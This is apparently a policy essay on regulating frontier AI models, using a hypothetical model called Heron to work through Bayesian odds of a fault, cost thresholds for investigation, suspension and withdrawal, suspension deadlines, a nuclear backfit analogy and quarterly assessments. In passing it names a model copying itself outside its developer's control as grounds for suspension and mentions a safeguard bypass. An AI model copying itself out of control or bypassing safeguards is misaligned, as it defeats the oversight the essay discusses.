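Suppose that 2% of models like Heron have a certain serious fault. A warning sign, such as an unusual pattern in the logs, appears in 80% of models with the fault and 5% of models without it. Out of 1,000 models, 20 have the fault and 16 of those show the sign. Of the other 980, 49 also show it. If Heron shows the sign, the chance that it has the fault is:

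16 ÷ (16 + 49) ≈ 25%

The sign has made the fault about twelve times as likely, but there is still a 75% chance that Heron is fine. Whether to suspend it depends on the costs. If P is the chance that the fault is real, H is the harm that a suspension would avoid if it is, and C is the cost of the suspension, then the authority should suspend when:

P × H > C

Suppose a month's suspension would cost customers and the developer $50 million, and a real fault would do $400 million of harm in that month. If a warning sign raises the chance of a real fault from 2% to 25%, the expected harm avoided by suspension rises from $8 million to about $100 million. Suspension would have been a mistake before the warning sign, but is worthwhile after it.

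Dividing the cost of any step by the harm it avoids gives the lowest chance at which the step is worth taking:

| Step | Cost | Harm avoided if the fault is real | Lowest chance that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | $2 million | $400 million | 0.5% |
| Suspend for a month | $50 million | $400 million | 12.5% |
| Withdraw | $1.5 billion | $2 billion | 75% |

An investigation takes few resources, so even a weak suspicion justifies one if it could find the fault a month sooner. Withdrawal hurts customers much more than a month's suspension because they lose the model for good and have to rebuild their products on another one. Over a year, withdrawal prevents less than twelve times the monthly harm, because attackers will soon be able to get the same help from rival models. If the probability of a fault is 25%, the authority should suspend Heron and investigate, but not withdraw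 it.

Suppose the investigation includes a second test, which comes out positive for 90% of faulty models and 5% of sound ones. If Heron's result is positive, the chance of a fault rises to about 85%, which is enough for withdrawal if nobody can repair the model. If the result is negative, the chance falls to about 3%, and Heron should go back on sale while the authority keeps watching it. These figures assume that the test's errors are independent of the warning sign's. If the same harmless behaviour can set off both, the second result adds much less evidence.

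Courts in civil cases usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. A judge who applied that standard to Heron would refuse to suspend it if there was a 25% chance that it had the fault, even though the suspension would prevent about twice as much expected harm as it caused. When deciding on a suspension, a judge should instead ask whether the evidence shows a substantial chance of serious harm. A judge can answer that question without deferring to the government, so Congress could keep the independent judge in Anthropic's draft and still let the government act on incomplete evidence.

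The formula depends on how common the fault is to begin with, and regulators often have little idea. If only 0.2% of models had the fault, the same warning sign would raise the chance to about 3%, too low for suspension. The formula also works poorly for very large harms. If the possible harm were $100 billion, a suspension costing $50 million would be worthwhile at a chance of one in 2,000, so almost any suspicion would be enough. Nobody can estimate chances that small with confidence. For such harms, the law would do better to list the evidence that justifies a suspension, such as a model having copied itself outside its developer's control.

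### Why a suspension needs its own deadline

If no new evidence arrives, the calculation gives the same answer every month. An authority that suspended Heron at 25% and then did nothing could extend the suspension indefinitely, and each extension would look justified. Only the investigation can change the figure, but the authority has little reason to hurry because delay mostly harms others.

A suspension also does more harm the longer it lasts. Many customers wait during the first week, but by the third month they have moved to a competitor. The temporary suspension has then done much of the damage of a withdrawal, on evidence that would never have justified withdrawing the system.

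An automatic end date puts pressure on the authority, but it could also let a dangerous model return to public use because a test ran late. The July FRONTIER Act addresses this by allowing renewals based on new findings. It also bars the secretary from issuing another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. A legislature could also require evidence of progress, such as completed tests, for a renewal, so that the authority cannot simply resubmit the old findings.

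### The nuclear backfit rule

Nuclear regulation allows approvals to be reopened while still protecting the licence holder. American nuclear plants run for decades under licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and engineers learn more about safety during that time. The NRC can require an old plant to change its equipment or procedures, which is called backfitting. Under its 1988 backfit rule, the NRC must normally first show that the change would substantially increase the overall protection of the public or of national security, and that this increase justifies the cost.

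The rule makes exceptions when a plant has broken an existing requirement or when a change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. In the second case, the NRC must order the change regardless of cost. An earlier version left this unclear, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 1987. When there is no time, the NRC can act first and write its justification afterwards. In 2012, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, it ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power because it judged this necessary for adequate protection.

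An AI authority with such a rule could always order a repair that was necessary to keep a model acceptably safe. It would have to justify the cost of making an already acceptable model safer. For example, if a stricter filter would cost Heron's customers $5 million a month in blocked work, the authority could not demand it to prevent $1 million of expected harm, but it probably could to prevent $20 million. Officials would have to give reasons for both kinds of order, but would not need a judge's permission to deal with a serious danger.

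This is a reasonable middle course, but it depends on knowing what "adequate" means. The NRC doesn't define it with a single number and relies on judgement, backed by decades of experience with a few reactor designs. An AI authority would start with much less experience, and officials who wanted to avoid a cost analysis could call every demand a matter of adequate protection.

The rule can also block useful improvements. In 2012 NRC staff recommended filters on the emergency vents of reactors similar to those at Fukushima. The measurable benefits were smaller than the cost, but the staff thought other considerations justified the filters. The commissioners did not require them. Rare disasters are hard to account for in a cost analysis, and this would be a bigger problem for AI. AI companies also need less protection from new demands than nuclear operators do, because a model is on sale for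 about a year, while operators need decades to recover the cost of building a plant.

### Assessing companies on a calendar

A government could also assess each company's strongest models every quarter instead of tying reviews to releases. These assessments could cover models used only internally, like the unreleased one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Launches would not have to wait for the assessments, and reviewers would not have to rush an approval before a deadline.

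The July FRONTIER Act partly does this. Its six-monthly reports would assess a company's safety framework, monitoring and safeguards, and cover internal use. Large developers would also send Commerce a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, unless they agreed on another schedule. But six months is a long interval for a model that may be on sale for only 12 months. It would usually be assessed twice, compared with four times under a quarterly schedule.

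Calendar reviews make the workload easier to predict. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so quarterly assessments would total about 20 a year, however many models the laboratories release, and the authority could spread them out. If each assessment takes six people three weeks, the total is 360 person-weeks a year, or about eight full-time staff. Testing every release instead could leave those eight people idle one month and overwhelmed the next.

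The drawback is that a new model could be on sale for up to three months before its first assessment, or about six weeks on average if releases come at random times. That delay may be acceptable for a hosted model that resembles its predecessor, but not for open weights, because nobody can reliably recall them after a bad result. Calendar reviews also would not have caught the Fable 5 bypass, which Amazon found in about two days. They can replace some pre-release testing, but urgent evidence still needs to trigger a review before the scheduled date.

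### Testing a combined rule

A law could combine these ideas in four parts:

1. The authority has up to 30 days to examine a frontier model before release. If it runs late, the developer may release a hosted model, but the authority must still finish and publish its review. Open weights have to wait.
2. Every three months, the authority reassesses each company's strongest models and any older ones with weaker safeguards.
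3. Between those dates, certain evidence obliges the authority to give a written answer within ten days. The list includes a serious incident, a safeguard failure that others can reproduce, and new software that makes a model much more capable.
4. The authority can suspend the dangerous use for 14 days. Only a judge can extend the suspension, for up to 30 days at a time, and the authority must show a substantial chance of serious harm and progress in its investigation.

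For Heron, the university's demonstration on 10 September would require an answer by 20 September. The authority could restrict agent programs on that day, but it would have to go before a judge by 4 October if it wanted more time.

Regulators and assessors can become too close to the companies they oversee, especially if those companies pay them. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits". The July FRONTIER Act would license verifiers and revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate repairs, which gives verifiers a reason to report problems. But injured people could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct. The combined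 rule relies more on outsiders, who could force the authority to respond in writing. An authority too close to the companies could still give a weak answer, but the answer would be public, so a journalist or a rival laboratory could point out its flaws.

Suppose the authority checks each of 20 models four times a year, and 2% of those 80 checks involve a model with a serious fault. If the checks are as accurate as the warning sign in the Heron example, they would produce about five alarms a year, four of them false. Suspending a whole model for a month each time would waste about $200 million. Restricting only the dangerous use might cost a fifth as much. Competitors may also submit allegations to hurt a rival, so the rule counts a safeguard failure only if others can reproduce it.

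A hostile official could still suspend a product for 14 days for political reasons, which may be enough to spoil a launch. The law could reduce this risk by requiring written reasons on the first day and barring a second suspension on the same facts, as the July FRONTIER Act does. It would also need to stop officials from using other laws to do the same thing, or they would go back to export controls. Favouritism towards a company is harder to prevent because courts seldom force an agency to act. States could provide a check if they kept their own powers. But a company might then face suspensions from several states at once, which is one reason companies want a single federal rule.

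The rule is most vulnerable to weak capacity. An authority without enough experts would finish its reviews late, answer petitions with form letters and lose in court for lack of evidence. The deadlines would then work in developers' favour, as they did for chemical companies before 2016. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private market of assessors built from scratch, because there are so few laboratories to cover. If money was short, the authority could drop the 30-day review for hosted models that differ little from their predecessors and keep the staff who respond to triggers. Those staff should take priority because an unanswered warning leaves a known danger in use, while a late routine review may miss a fault.
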